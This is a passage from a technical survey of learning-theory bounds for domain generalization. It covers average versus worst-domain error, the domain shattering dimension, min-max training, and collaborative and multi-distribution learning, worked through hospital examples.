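The second is that the leaf did appear, but its list has an extra condition that the new patient fails. To see how often this happens, put the new patient together with the $m$ training patients from the leaf. A particular extra condition causes a mistake only if the new patient is the only one of the $m+1$ who fails it. Since any of them could equally well have been the new one, the probability is at most $1/(m+1)$. There are at most $2n$ possible conditions, two for each feature, so this source adds at most $2n/(m+1)$. Together,

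$$\text{expected average error} \;\le\; \sum_{\ell} p_\ell(1-p_\ell)^d + \frac{2n}{m+1} \;<\; \frac{s}{d} + \frac{2n}{m}.$$

The last step uses the fact that $p(1-p)^d$ is never more than $1/d$, whatever $p$ is, and that there are at most $s$ leaves.

Suppose the tree has 100 equally likely leaves, 50 of them positive (their patients are ill), and that $m$ is so large that we can ignore the second term. The probability that 300 training domains include no example of a given leaf is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. On average, the learner therefore misses about 2.5 of the 50 positive leaves, and it labels every patient in them healthy. Each leaf is 1% of the meta-distribution, so the average error is only about 2.5%, even though the error is 1 on every missed leaf and 0 on all the others.

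The theorem holds here by a wide margin, since its bound on the expected average error is $100/300$, or 33%. It allows the total failures because it bounds only the average.

| Training domains | Limit from the theorem | Expected average error | Chance of total failure on at least one leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 300 | 33% | 2.5% | 93% |
| 500 | 20% | 0.33% | 28% |
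| 700 | 14% | 0.04% | 4% |

With 500 training domains, the tool is wrong about one patient in 300 on average, but there is more than a one-in-four chance that for some leaf, it gives every patient the wrong answer.

In this example, one tree labels every patient correctly in every domain, so the domains' labels never conflict. The failures come entirely from the limited number of training domains, and with unlimited training domains the learner would make no errors on any leaf.

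A different default answer would change how the learner fails but not its average error. Suppose the learner also made lists for the negative leaves and tossed a coin for each patient who fit no list. After 300 training domains, it would be at chance level on about 4.9 leaves instead of failing totally on about 2.5, and its average error would still be about 2.5%. Instead of tossing a coin, it could refer those patients, about 5% of the total, to a doctor.

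### Features that work in every domain

The third setting of Garg and colleagues leads to a much stronger result. In their example, a predictor must classify web pages from university computer science departments as belonging to students or faculty. In the training pages, which came from four universities, the token "19" was a good sign of a student page because the data included download times and someone had downloaded the student pages of some universities at 7 p.m. (19:00).

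Their algorithm measures how strongly each feature correlates with the label in each training domain, and drops any feature whose correlation is weak in at least one domain. In the experiment, they used a softer version that penalizes features whose correlation varies across domains. This version generally had lower error than ordinary feature selection on pages from 100 other universities.

The theorem assumes that a set of robust features determines the label without error, that these features have the same distribution in every domain, and that each correlates with the label by more than a set amount. The other features are misleading, and each must have a clearly weaker correlation in more than 10% of domains. If each domain has enough examples to measure the correlations accurately, a misleading feature remains after $d$ training domains with probability at most $0.9^d$. For the 547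 words in the university data, 89 domains would be enough to remove all the misleading ones with 95% probability, if the assumptions held. Ten times as many words would require only 22 more domains.

The average error in this setting can't hide a bad domain. Once the learner has found the robust features, it uses only information that has the same distribution, and the same relation to the label, on every domain, so its error is also the same on every domain. This result depends mostly on the assumptions, which a developer with data from four universities has few ways to check.

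### How many training domains any learner needs

Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* (2024), prove a limit in the other direction, on how low an average error any learner can guarantee. They let the learner have unlimited data from each of $n$ training domains. They consider $k$ types of patient that the class $H$ can label in every possible way, and assume that $H$ contains the rule with the lowest possible average error and that $n$ is at least the VC dimension of $H$. Domains may disagree about a type, but at least a share $(1+h)/2$ of them favor the same label, where $h$ is between 0 and 1. For the hardest meta-distribution of this kind, their theorem gives

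$$\text{excess average error} \;\ge\; c\,\min\!\left(\frac{k-1}{nh},\ \sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}\right),$$

where the excess is measured from the best rule and $c$ is a constant.

The problem is like finding which way a coin is biased. Each training domain, such as a hospital, is one toss, and more patients from the same hospital only confirm the result of that toss. If 51% of hospitals favor one label and 49% favor the other, it takes thousands of hospitals to tell which label is in the majority. When $h$ is small, the number of domains needed for an excess error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, just as the number of examples does in agnostic learning.

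The factor $k-1$ is doubtful for the domains in their proof. Each of those domains contains all $k$ types, so a learner with unlimited data gets $k$ labels from each domain. If it takes a majority vote over the domains for each type, its expected excess error is at most about $0.61/\sqrt{n}$, however large $k$ is. This objection does not affect the dependence on $1/\varepsilon^2$. The factor $k-1$ is correct if different domains can contain different types, since each domain might then provide a label for only one type.

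Wang and colleagues use the theorem to explain why specialized methods have done no better than guessing on a benchmark with two training domains. The theorem is too weak to explain this alone, because the constant in the proof is $1/54$ and $n$ must be at least the VC dimension, so the guaranteed excess is at most about 1.9 percentage points. They suggest that the true limit may be higher when there are fewer domains than the VC dimension.

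Their experiments support the simpler claim that more domains help. In one, the task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Each image also has a color that predicts the label to a degree that varies by domain. On a test domain where color does not predict the label, pooled training reached 67.0% accuracy with four training domains, 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192, close to the 75% possible from the digit's shape alone. Since they drew the training domains evenly from the whole range of color-label relationships, this test domain has the same distribution as the mixture of all domains. The accuracies therefore measure average performance and are not direct evidence about domains where color is most misleading.

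### When pooled training is already close to the best

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022) compare pooled training with the best possible learner in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*. They assume covariate shift throughout, which means that a given input has the same probability of each label in every domain, and domains differ only in how common each input is. For typical classes, the excess average error of pooled training is then at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{mn} + 1/\sqrt{n}$. They also prove that no learner can guarantee a smaller order of error on every such problem.

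The proof combines two extreme cases. If there is only one domain, the learner has $mn$ ordinary examples. If every domain consists of a single labeled case repeated $m$ times, the learner has only $n$ different examples, so it loses no information by keeping only one from each domain.

Gouk and colleagues then restrict how much the domains can differ, and again find that little improvement over pooled training is possible. These restrictions also affect how far the worst-domain error can exceed the average. The last column of the table follows directly from their definitions, for a predictor with average error $a$.

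| Assumption, in addition to covariate shift | Order of excess average error under pooled training | Limit on the error of almost every domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1/\sqrt{mn} + 1/\sqrt{n}$ | None |
| No rule's error differs by more than $\sigma$ between domains | $1/\sqrt{mn} + \sigma$, or as above if that is lower | $a + \sigma$ |
| No input is more than $\rho$ times as likely in one domain as in another | $\rho/\sqrt{mn}$, if some rule in $H$ is perfect | $\rho a$ |

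As an example of the second row, suppose all hospitals treat the same two age groups, and older patients make up 60% to 70% of patients at each. If patients of the same age group are alike in all hospitals, no rule's error can differ by more than 0.1 between hospitals. An average error of 0.05 then guarantees an error of at most 0.15 at almost every hospital. In the third row, an average error of 0.02 and a ratio of 10 give a limit of 0.2, and a lot of data from a single hospital can be enough for training. The decision-tree example falls under the first row. Its leaves have no patients in common, so $\sigma$ can be as large as 1 and no finite $\rho$ exists.

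Gouk and colleagues conclude that no general-purpose method can do much better than pooled training in these settings. Their conclusion concerns the order of magnitude of the excess error on the hardest problems, and they note that constant factors matter more when there are few domains. It does not rule out larger gains from methods that rely on special knowledge, such as the feature selection of Garg and colleagues. It is also not an argument against min-max training, because the comparison uses only average error.

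## Theorems that bound the share of domains with high error

An average error limits the share of bad domains only when the average is far below the threshold. In their 2025 paper, Dwork and colleagues bound the share directly. Given examples from $n$ domains drawn at random from $P$, their learner must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, output a rule $h$ that meets the guarantee for almost every domain:

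$$\Pr_{D\sim P}[\mathrm{err}_D(h) > \tau] \le \gamma.$$

The theorems assume only that $H$ contains a universal predictor whose error is at most $\tau - \alpha$ on every domain drawn from $P$, where $\alpha$ is called the margin. With a threshold of $\tau = 0.3$ and a margin of $\alpha = 0.1$, some rule in $H$ must have an error of at most 0.2 at every hospital. The learner is not given this rule and does not have to match its error, since errors up to 0.3 are acceptable.

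The theorems assume nothing else about how the domains are related, though the universal predictor limits how much the labels at two hospitals can differ. If two hospitals have the same patients but opposite labels for a share $q$ of them, any rule's errors at the two hospitals add up to at least $q$. A rule with error 0.2 at both can therefore exist only if $q$ is at most 0.4.

### The domain shattering dimension

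The number of training domains a learner needs depends on how the rules and the domains interact. For example, if the rules in $H$ differ only in how they label children, and every hospital in $G$ treats only adults, then all rules have the same error at any given hospital. The learner therefore needs no training domains, however many rules and hospitals there are.

Dwork and colleagues measure this interaction with the domain shattering dimension. The class $H$ shatters a set $S$ of domains if, for every subset $E$ of $S$, it contains a rule $h_E$ with

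$$\mathrm{err}_D(h_E) < \tau-\alpha \ \text{ for every } D \in E, \qquad \mathrm{err}_D(h_E) > \tau \ \text{ for every other } D \in S.$$

The domain shattering dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that $H$ shatters.

Suppose there are two hospitals, and $H$ contains rules that flag every patient whose blood value is above a cutoff. At hospital A, 40% of patients are ill with a value of 25. At hospital B, 18% are ill with a value of 15, and 18% are healthy with a value of 35. The other patients at both hospitals are easy cases, either healthy with a value below 10 or ill with a value above 40. The threshold is 0.3 and the margin is 0.1, so an error below 0.2 is good and an error above 0.3 is bad.

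| Cutoff | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.18 | good at both |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | good at A, bad at B |
| 30 | 0.40 | 0.36 | bad at both |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.18 | bad at A, good at B |

All four patterns occur, so the cutoffs shatter the two hospitals. Cutoffs of 10 and 20 are both perfect at A, but only one is good at B, so a developer with unlimited data from A alone could not tell which to use.

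Shattering three hospitals takes eight rules, one for each pattern of good and bad, and shattering $d$ hospitals takes $2^d$. If a pattern is missing, data from some hospitals may be informative about the others. For example, if every rule that is good at A and B has an error of at most 0.3 at a third hospital, a developer whose rule is good at A and B can rely on it at the third too.

Raising the threshold can lower the dimension. If we raise it to 0.37 and still count only errors below 0.2 as good, no cutoff in the table is bad at B, so these four rules no longer shatter the two hospitals.

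### Why the threshold must be the same for all domains

Learning theory already had a similar measure for functions with numerical values, the fat-shattering dimension. *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension* (2023) describes it as a version of the VC dimension that depends on a scale. When the fat-shattering dimension is finite, measured averages approach the true ones for all functions in the class at once, which is called uniform convergence. One could apply this dimension here by treating each rule's error as a function of the domain.

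Dwork and colleagues explain that using the fat-shattering dimension would overestimate the number of training domains needed. It allows a different threshold for each domain, and a threshold can be any value that the functions can fall above and below by the required margin. Suppose every rule has an error of either 0.05 or 0.25 at each of 1,000 hospitals, and every combination occurs. With a threshold of 0.15 and a margin of 0.1, the rules can split the hospitals in every possible way, so the fat-shattering dimension is at least 1,000. But a developer who accepts errors up to 0.3 can use any of the rules without data from any hospital, and the domain shattering dimension at 0.3 is zero.

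They also object that earlier results on the fat-shattering dimension lose a constant factor in the margin. According to *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026), the classical theorem guarantees uniform convergence only at a scale at least ten times the one at which the dimension is finite. Measuring errors to within 0.1 would therefore require a finite dimension at a scale of 0.01 or smaller. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* closes this gap, so the problem of varying thresholds is now the main reason to use the newer measure.

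### The guarantee for min-max training

Dwork and colleagues prove their upper bound for min-max training, which picks the rule with the lowest error on its worst training domain. They assume the learner can measure every rule's error on every training domain to within $\varepsilon$. This takes on the order of $(\mathrm{VC}(H) + \log(n/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ labeled examples from each domain, where $\mathrm{VC}(H)$ is the VC dimension of $H$.

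If the universal predictor's error is at most $\tau - \alpha - 2\varepsilon$, the rule that min-max training picks satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr_{D\sim P}[\mathrm{err}_D(\hat h) > \tau] \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{d\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}\right).$$

Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling the number of training domains halves the bound on the share of domains with high error. Pooled training has no such guarantee, since it may produce a rule with error 0.5 on half the domains even when another rule has error 0.3 on all of them.

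The proof of the guarantee has two steps, one for the training domains and one for new domains. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, the margin is 0.06 and measurements are accurate to within 0.02, so that the universal predictor's error is at most 0.2 everywhere. Its measured error is then below 0.22 at every training hospital. Min-max training picks a rule whose largest measured error is no higher than the universal predictor's, so its true error is below 0.24 at every training hospital. The second step shows that a rule with errors below 0.24 at all the training hospitals has an error above 0.3 at only a small share of new ones.

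The algorithm uses neither $\tau$ nor $\alpha$, so a developer can train the rule once and apply the guarantee at different thresholds. A higher threshold allows a wider margin, which can reduce $d$ and therefore the limit on the share of hospitals that miss the threshold. The algorithm and proof also work for predictors with more than two labels or with numerical outputs.

Only the first step requires the assumption of a universal predictor. The second step applies to any rule with error below $\tau-\alpha$ on every training domain, however the developer found it. If pooled training produces a rule that meets this bound at every training hospital, that rule has the same guarantee as one from min-max training. A developer can therefore check the training errors instead of assuming that a universal predictor exists.

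A single unusual training domain can make this check fail. If one hospital's records contain random labels, every rule has an error of about 0.5 there. Min-max training then barely favors a rule with an error of 0.1 at all the other hospitals over one with 0.45. In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork and colleagues let the learner ignore a small share of the training domains, which also greatly reduces the number of labeled examples needed, but not the number of domains.

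### How the proof works

If a fixed rule is bad on more than a share $\gamma$ of all domains, the probability that $n$ random training domains include none of its bad ones is at most $(1-\gamma)^n$, as in the earlier calculation for test hospitals. But the learner picks its rule after seeing the training domains, and with enough rules to choose from, a bad one may do well on those domains by luck. The proof therefore has to bound the probability that at least one bad rule does so.

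For a finite class of rules, we can multiply $(1-\gamma)^n$ by the number of rules. Shattering 20 domains takes at least $2^{20}$ rules, or about a million. For a class of exactly that size, 1,678 training domains are enough to limit the bad-domain share to 1% with 95% confidence, assuming we measure the error on each domain exactly.

Most classes contain infinitely many rules, so Dwork and colleagues count patterns of good and bad domains rather than rules. Each rule labels a domain "good" if its error there is below $\tau-\alpha$, "bad" if its error is above $\tau$, and "undecided" if in between. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2022) studies functions like these, which leave some inputs unlabeled. The VC dimension of these labelings is the domain shattering dimension, because both definitions require the rules to produce every pattern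 of good and bad on a set of domains.

The rest of the proof follows a standard argument from learning theory, with domains in place of data points:

1. Imagine a second set of $n$ random domains. A rule that is bad on more than a share $\gamma$ of all domains will, with probability at least one half, be bad on more than $\gamma n/2$ of these.
2. Merge the two sets and split the $2n$ domains at random into two halves. The rule can mislead the learner only if all its bad domains land in the second half. If a rule is bad at four of 20 hospitals, this happens with a probability of 4.3%. For a rule with more than $\gamma n/2$ bad domains, the probability is at most $(1-\gamma/4)^n$.
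3. Count the different patterns that the rules can produce on the $2n$ domains, and multiply the probability by that number.

If no domain were undecided, a classical result would limit the number of patterns on $n$ domains to about $(en/d)^d$, where $e \approx 2.718$. Undecided domains make counting harder because each must first be assigned to one side. Alon and colleagues proved that $n^{O(d\log n)}$ complete patterns are enough to match every rule wherever it is decided. The logarithm of this number is on the order of $d\log^2 n$, which gives that term in the bound.

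The patterns cannot always be completed in a way that lets the classical result apply. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) mentions an example from the same work by Alon and colleagues, a class of partly undecided functions that is easy to learn but that no ordinary class of finite VC dimension can represent.

The theorem does not limit how many new domains are undecided. A rule with errors below 0.24 at every training hospital might have errors of 0.29 at the majority of new hospitals. This is within the 0.3 threshold, but the training results would make the rule look better than it is.

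### How many training domains any learner needs

Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which holds for every learner, including one with unlimited data from each training domain. For $\gamma$ below 1/8 and $\delta$ below 1/4, it implies

$$\gamma \ge \frac{d}{16n}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad n \ge \frac{d}{16\gamma}.$$

With $d = 20$ and $\gamma = 1\%$, the learner needs at least $20/0.16 = 125$ training domains. The table gives the requirement for other values, rounded up.

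| Domain shattering dimension | 5% of domains may be bad | 1% may be bad | 0.1% may be bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 32 | 313 |
| 20 | 25 | 125 | 1,250 |
| 100 | 125 | 625 | 6,250 |

One qualification is that the bound applies to a slightly larger family of domains than $G$. For some families, the learner needs no training domains even though $d$ is large. For example, if no two hospitals share any kind of patient, and the learner is given in advance a description of every hospital in the family, it can assign each kind of patient the label that is best at the one hospital where such patients occur.

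To prevent this, Dwork and colleagues add a companion to each of the $d$ shattered domains. The companion mixes cases from the original, with their labels reversed, with easy cases that every rule in $H$ gets right. With a threshold of 0.3 and a margin of 0.1, about 29% of the companion's cases have reversed labels. A rule in $H$ with an error below 0.2 on the original has an error above 0.22 on the companion, and one with an error above 0.3 on the original has an error below 0.2 on the companion. Adding the companions does not change $d$.

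The lower bound also requires the learner to meet a stricter threshold than $\tau$. In the same example, it applies to a learner that must keep its error below about 0.222, whereas the upper bound guarantees only 0.3. The stricter threshold is still above the universal predictor's error, which is below 0.2. But the lower bound does not show that a developer who would accept an error of 0.3 needs 125 domains.

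The 125 comes from a meta-distribution with one common domain and 20 rare ones. The common domain has a probability of 96% and contains only easy cases, while each rare domain has a probability of 0.2%. For each rare domain, a coin toss decides beforehand whether it is the original or its companion. No rule meets the stricter threshold on both, so the learner can only guess for the rare domains it has not seen. If more than half of the rare domains are unseen, then with probability at least one half the learner guesses wrong on enough of them for the bad-domain share to exceed 1%.

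The learner therefore has to see at least ten of the 20 rare domains. The expected number of rare domains in $n$ draws is $0.04n$, and by Markov's inequality the actual number is at most twice that with probability at least one half. Setting $0.08n$ equal to 10 gives $n = 125$. Markov's inequality is quite loose here, since 125 training domains include only five rare ones on average. Calculating the probability directly raises the requirement for this meta-distribution to more than 300 training domains.

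The number of training domains in this bound grows like $1/\gamma$, so halving the allowed share doubles the number required. In the theorem by Wang and colleagues about average error, the number can grow like $1/\varepsilon^2$. The difference comes from the universal predictor, a rule that is good on every domain. When one exists, a learner can eliminate any other rule that is bad on even one training domain. Without one, the learner may have to find out which of two rules is right at 51% of hospitals, which takes data from many more hospitals.

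Dwork and colleagues describe their upper and lower bounds as matching up to a factor of $\log^2 n$, but this factor can be large, and the upper bound also contains an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1 and the logarithms were natural, the upper bound for $d = 20$, $\gamma = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$ would be about 320,000 training domains, at which $\log^2 n$ is about 160. The lower bound is 125. The theorems show what the number of domains depends on, but a hospital network couldn't use them to decide how many members to recruit.

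### The link to VC dimension

The cutoff rules in the earlier table have VC dimension 1 but shatter two hospitals, so the domain shattering dimension can be larger than the VC dimension. Dwork and colleagues show how much larger. For any family of domains and any threshold,

$$d = O\big(\mathrm{VC}(H)\cdot\log(1/\alpha)\big).$$

The proof again counts patterns. If $H$ shatters $k$ domains, it contains $2^k$ rules, any two of which differ in error by more than $\alpha$ on at least one of the domains. A sample of about $k/\alpha^2$ cases from each domain can reproduce the errors of all these rules closely enough to keep them distinct. The rules therefore label the combined sample, of about $k^2/\alpha^2$ cases, in $2^k$ different ways. The VC dimension of $H$ limits how many ways its rules can label a sample of that size, so $k$ is at most on the order of $\mathrm{VC}(H)\log(1/\alpha)$.

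Any class that is PAC learnable on a single distribution is therefore also learnable in this sense, for every family of domains with a universal predictor. A developer who knows that a class has finite VC dimension can conclude that some finite number of training hospitals is enough, without a theory of how hospitals differ.

The logarithm cannot be removed in general. Dwork and colleagues construct three domains that cutoff rules shatter if the margin is below 1/36, and ten that cutoff rules shatter if it is below 1/4,100. As the margin approaches zero, the number of shattered domains grows without limit, even though the VC dimension of cutoff rules stays at 1.

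Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) show in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* that uniform convergence can fail without a margin. They also want to limit the share of bad domains, but their predictors may output several labels at once, such as "ill or healthy". A domain counts as good if, for every label, the predictor omits that label in less than a fixed share of the cases where the label is correct. Linear rules on a single numerical feature can shatter at most twice as many domains as there are labels, but with two or more features they can shatter any number of domains, so uniform convergence fails.

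Tsibulsky and colleagues recover a finite number by restricting the domains. They assume that the cases with a given label follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in every domain, which may shift and grow or shrink but not change shape. Dwork and colleagues need no such restriction for their own measure of error. Linear rules on $p$ features have VC dimension $p+1$, so for a fixed margin the domain shattering dimension is at most on the order of $p$. In exchange, errors between $\tau - \alpha$ and $\tau$ count as neither good nor bad.

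### Similar domains

The domain shattering dimension can also be much smaller than the VC dimension. Suppose no rule's error differs by more than 0.1 between any two hospitals, and the margin is 0.1. A rule with an error below 0.2 at one hospital then has an error below 0.3 at every other, so no rule can be good at one hospital and bad at another. $H$ therefore can't shatter two hospitals, and the dimension is at most 1.

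In this case one training hospital is enough, because any rule with an error below 0.2 there meets the threshold at every hospital. One hospital can also be enough when domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, and only by a limited factor, as in one setting that Gouk and colleagues study. If that factor is at most 1.21, a rule with an error below 0.247 at one hospital has an error below 0.3 at all of them.

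If the hospitals fall into several groups, with similar errors inside each group, the dimension is at most the number of groups, because a shattered set can contain only one hospital from each. Ideally, the learner would train on a hospital from every group, but a random sample can easily miss a rare group.

### The share that remains

If $\gamma$ is 1% and 1,000 hospitals drawn from $P$ adopt the tool, it could still be wrong about every patient at an expected ten of them, and the theorem does not help identify those hospitals.

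Larger samples of domains reduce this share but in general do not eliminate it. Suppose one kind of hospital has a probability of 0.1%, and $H$ contains two rules that differ only at that kind, where one is always right and the other always wrong. A sample of 1,000 training hospitals has a 37% chance of not including the rare kind, and the learner then has no basis for choosing between the rules. With 10,000 training hospitals, the chance of missing it is below 0.01%, but another kind could have a probability of one in 10,000. For any fixed number of training domains, some meta-distribution contains domains rare enough for the learner to miss.

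We can avoid this conclusion only by assuming more, for example that the domains are similar, or that the hospitals form a known list and all supply data. Dwork and colleagues describe their goal as low error on "essentially all domains", which still allows high error on a few, so a patient at a hospital unlike any in the training data may get inaccurate predictions.

The dimension $d$ is also hard to calculate. It depends on every pattern the rules can produce, as the VC dimension does, and on every domain in $G$, including those nobody has observed. A developer who finds that the rules shatter five known hospitals learns that $d$ is at least 5, but can't rule out a larger value from known hospitals alone. The VC dimension gives an upper limit on $d$, though possibly a very loose one.

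This makes it hard to choose $H$. A larger class is more likely to contain a universal predictor, but it may also shatter more domains and so require more training hospitals. Dwork and colleagues leave the choice as an open problem. They also ask whether unlabeled data from the new domain, as in the blood-testing problem of Blanchard and colleagues, would reduce the number of training domains needed. The lower bound does not apply to a learner that adapts to each new domain in this way, because it covers only a single fixed rule.

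### Do differences between training domains help?

The result for similar domains suggests that learning is easier when domains differ less. But Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (AAAI-26) that pooled training works better when the training domains differ more.

Their main experiment uses the colored handwritten digits described earlier, where the digit's shape predicts the recorded label 75% of the time. In the first version, color is misleading for 10% of the images in one training domain and 20% in the other. In the second version, it is misleading for 10% and 50%. They test both versions on a domain where color is misleading for 90% of the images. Pooled training was 28.3% accurate on that domain in the first version and 49.5% accurate in the second. On the domain where color is misleading for only 10% of the images, accuracy fell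 from 83.6% in the first version to 76.3% in the second.

Average accuracy over three test domains hardly changed from the first version (63.7%) to the second (64.0%), though one of the three domains was different. These averages don't show that accuracy on the worst domain rose by 21 percentage points, to 49.5%. That is still chance level for two labels, and a model trained on gray images reached 64.5% on the same domain.

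The experiment does not show that the difference between the training domains caused the improvement. Merging equal amounts of data from one domain where color misleads 10% of the time and another where it misleads 50% of the time gives the same distribution as merging two identical domains where it misleads 30% of the time, so training on the pooled data works the same way in both cases. The average reliability of color fell from 85% to 70% between the two versions, and since shape is right 75% of the time, shape became the better clue in the merged data.

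Min-max training, by contrast, responds to differences between domains. The table compares a rule that uses only color with a rule that uses only shape. The shape rule has an error of 0.25 in every domain.

| How often color misleads in the two training domains | Average error of the color rule | Largest error of the color rule | Choice of pooled training | Choice of min-max training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
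| 10% and 20% | 0.15 | 0.20 | color | color |
| 20% and 20% | 0.20 | 0.20 | color | color |
| 10% and 30% | 0.20 | 0.30 | color | shape |
| 30% and 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 | shape | shape |
| 10% and 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 | shape | shape |

When the average is 20%, pooled training picks color whether or not the domains differ, but min-max training picks shape if they do. Real networks combine both clues, so their accuracy changes more gradually. Still, in Zheng and Teng's results, invariant risk minimization, which uses domain labels to look for a single predictor that is optimal in every training domain, gained more than pooled training did. Its accuracy on the hardest domain rose from 15.2% to 57.4%.

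Zheng and Teng's regression example has the same problem. One input causes the outcome, and another is a copy of the outcome with added noise. Pooled training relies less on the copy as the average noise variance increases. They compare three domains with noise variances from 1 to 3 and thirty domains with variances from 1 to 30. The thirty domains differ more from each other, but their average variance is also higher, at 15.5 instead of 2. Pooled training would reach the same solution on thirty identical domains with a variance of 15.5.

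Zheng and Teng also support their argument with theorems, but these can't be correct as written. For any estimated rule and any $\varepsilon \ge 0$, they give an upper bound on the share of training domains on which the rule differs from the ideal one by at least $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, every rule meets this condition on every domain, so the share is always 1, but the bound can be far below 1.

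*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026), a follow-up on how many examples each domain must supply, has a similar problem. Its proof assumes that one shared rule fits the training domains at least as well as a separate rule for each. This assumption fails if two hospitals give opposite labels to the same patients, because each hospital can have a perfect rule of its own, while any shared rule has an average error of 0.5.

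The more similar the domains in the whole family are, the fewer training domains a learner needs. But if the future domains will be varied, a learner that compares errors between domains still benefits from varied training domains, because each one can eliminate rules that would fail on others like it. In the table, a domain where color misleads 30% of the time is enough for min-max training to reject the color rule, which would have an error of 0.9 on the test domain.

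## Theorems for fixed domains and for adversarially chosen ones

The theorems so far treat training domains and future domains as random draws from one meta-distribution. A hospital network may have no grounds for that assumption. It may only want a rule that works at each of its own members, which form a fixed list. A learner can then keep the maximum error across members low with surprisingly few labeled records. Or the network may want to pass the rule on to a hospital that differs from its members in unknown ways. No learner can guarantee a low error there, and theorists have had to settle for a weaker result.

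### One rule for a fixed list of hospitals

Let $k$ be the number of hospitals on the list, all of which supply labeled records, and let $d$ now stand for the VC dimension of $H$. A developer could learn a separate rule for each hospital from that hospital's records alone, which takes $k$ times as many records as a single hospital needs. In *Collaborative PAC Learning*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2017) asked how many fewer records the hospitals would need if they learned together. They assume that one rule in $H$ makes no mistakes at any of the hospitals.

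The problem is easier when each participant may receive its own rule, as when the branches of a department store decide which items to sell. The learner draws examples from an equal mixture of all $k$ domains and finds a rule with an average error of at most $\varepsilon/4$. By Markov's inequality, the rule's error is at most $\varepsilon/2$ on at least half of the domains. The learner identifies these domains by testing the rule on a small sample from each one. The participants from those domains keep the rule, and the learner starts again with the rest. With 100 participants, everyone has a good rule after at most seven rounds.

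Hospitals are likely to want a common rule, which is harder. Taking a vote among the rules from different rounds is not enough, because a rule from a late round may do badly at hospitals that dropped out early. Blum and colleagues therefore keep sampling from every hospital. They group the hospitals by how many of the rules so far have failed there, and train each new rule on all the groups at once, so that it does well at most hospitals in every group.

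For 100 hospitals, this produces 87 rules, at least 53 of which are good at any given hospital. The final prediction is their majority vote. For the vote to be wrong about a patient, at least 44 rules must be wrong. At most 34 of these can be rules that fail at that hospital, so at least ten good rules must be wrong about the same patient. The vote's error at every hospital is therefore at most six times the error allowed for a good rule.

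When $k$ is about as large as $d$, this method needs on the order of $\ln^2 k$ times as many examples as learning for one hospital. Chen, Zhang and Zhou (2018), in *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights*, reduced the factor to $\ln k$. They also proved that no learner can avoid a factor of this order when $k$ is at most polynomial in $d$.

Up to logarithms, the total number of examples is $(d+k)/\varepsilon$, while learning for each hospital separately takes $dk/\varepsilon$. The product $dk$ comes from measuring every rule in $H$ accurately at every hospital, which Blum and colleagues prove always takes a factor of $k$ more examples. Their method measures only a few dozen rules at the individual hospitals. Finding a good rule for a mixture takes a number of examples proportional to $d$, and checking one rule at $k$ hospitals takes a number proportional to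 $k$, so the two numbers add instead of multiplying.

### When no rule is perfect

When no rule is perfect, the natural target is the lowest maximum error that any rule in $H$ achieves on the $k$ domains. A learner succeeds if its maximum error is at most $\varepsilon$ above this target. This problem is called multi-distribution learning. For example, if some rule has an error of at most 0.2 at every hospital, a learner with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ must have an error of at most 0.3 at every hospital.

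For several years the best algorithms needed far more data than the known lower bound of about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$. According to *Open Problem* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023), they needed an additional $dk/\varepsilon$ or $d/\varepsilon^4$ examples, whichever was smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 hospitals, a VC dimension of 1,000 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, both are 10 million, while the lower bound is about 200,000.

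Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, closed the gap up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm plays a game between a learner and an adversary, as earlier ones did. Each hospital starts with the same weight, and every round has two steps:

1. The learner picks the rule with the lowest error on the weighted mixture of hospitals.
2. The adversary measures that rule's error $\hat r_i$ at each hospital $i$ and multiplies the hospital's weight by $e^{\eta \hat r_i}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Hospitals where the rule does badly gain weight.

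After about $\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, the algorithm outputs all the rules it picked, with instructions to choose one at random for each prediction.

The savings come from reusing records between rounds. The number of records that the learner takes from a hospital is proportional to the largest weight the hospital ever reaches. If each of 100 hospitals held nearly all the weight at some point, the learner would need about 100 times the basic amount, but Zhang and colleagues prove that this can't happen. A hospital's weight takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to double from 1/8 to 1/4, and the whole game is only a logarithmic factor longer, so very few hospitals can reach a weight of 1/4. A finer version of the argument covers small weights. The total is therefore close to the basic amount, $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$.

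Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, independently reached nearly the same rate. Peng starts with an algorithm that needs $(d+k)/\varepsilon^4$ examples and runs it inside each round at a coarser accuracy. This narrows the range of errors in the game, which reduces the number of rounds and lowers the number of examples needed to $(d+k)/\varepsilon^3$. Repeating the step with the improved algorithm lowers the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ to 8/3, and further repetitions bring it as close to 2 as desired. The method takes exponential computing time, whereas the one by Zhang and colleagues needs only a routine that finds the best rule for a weighted data set.

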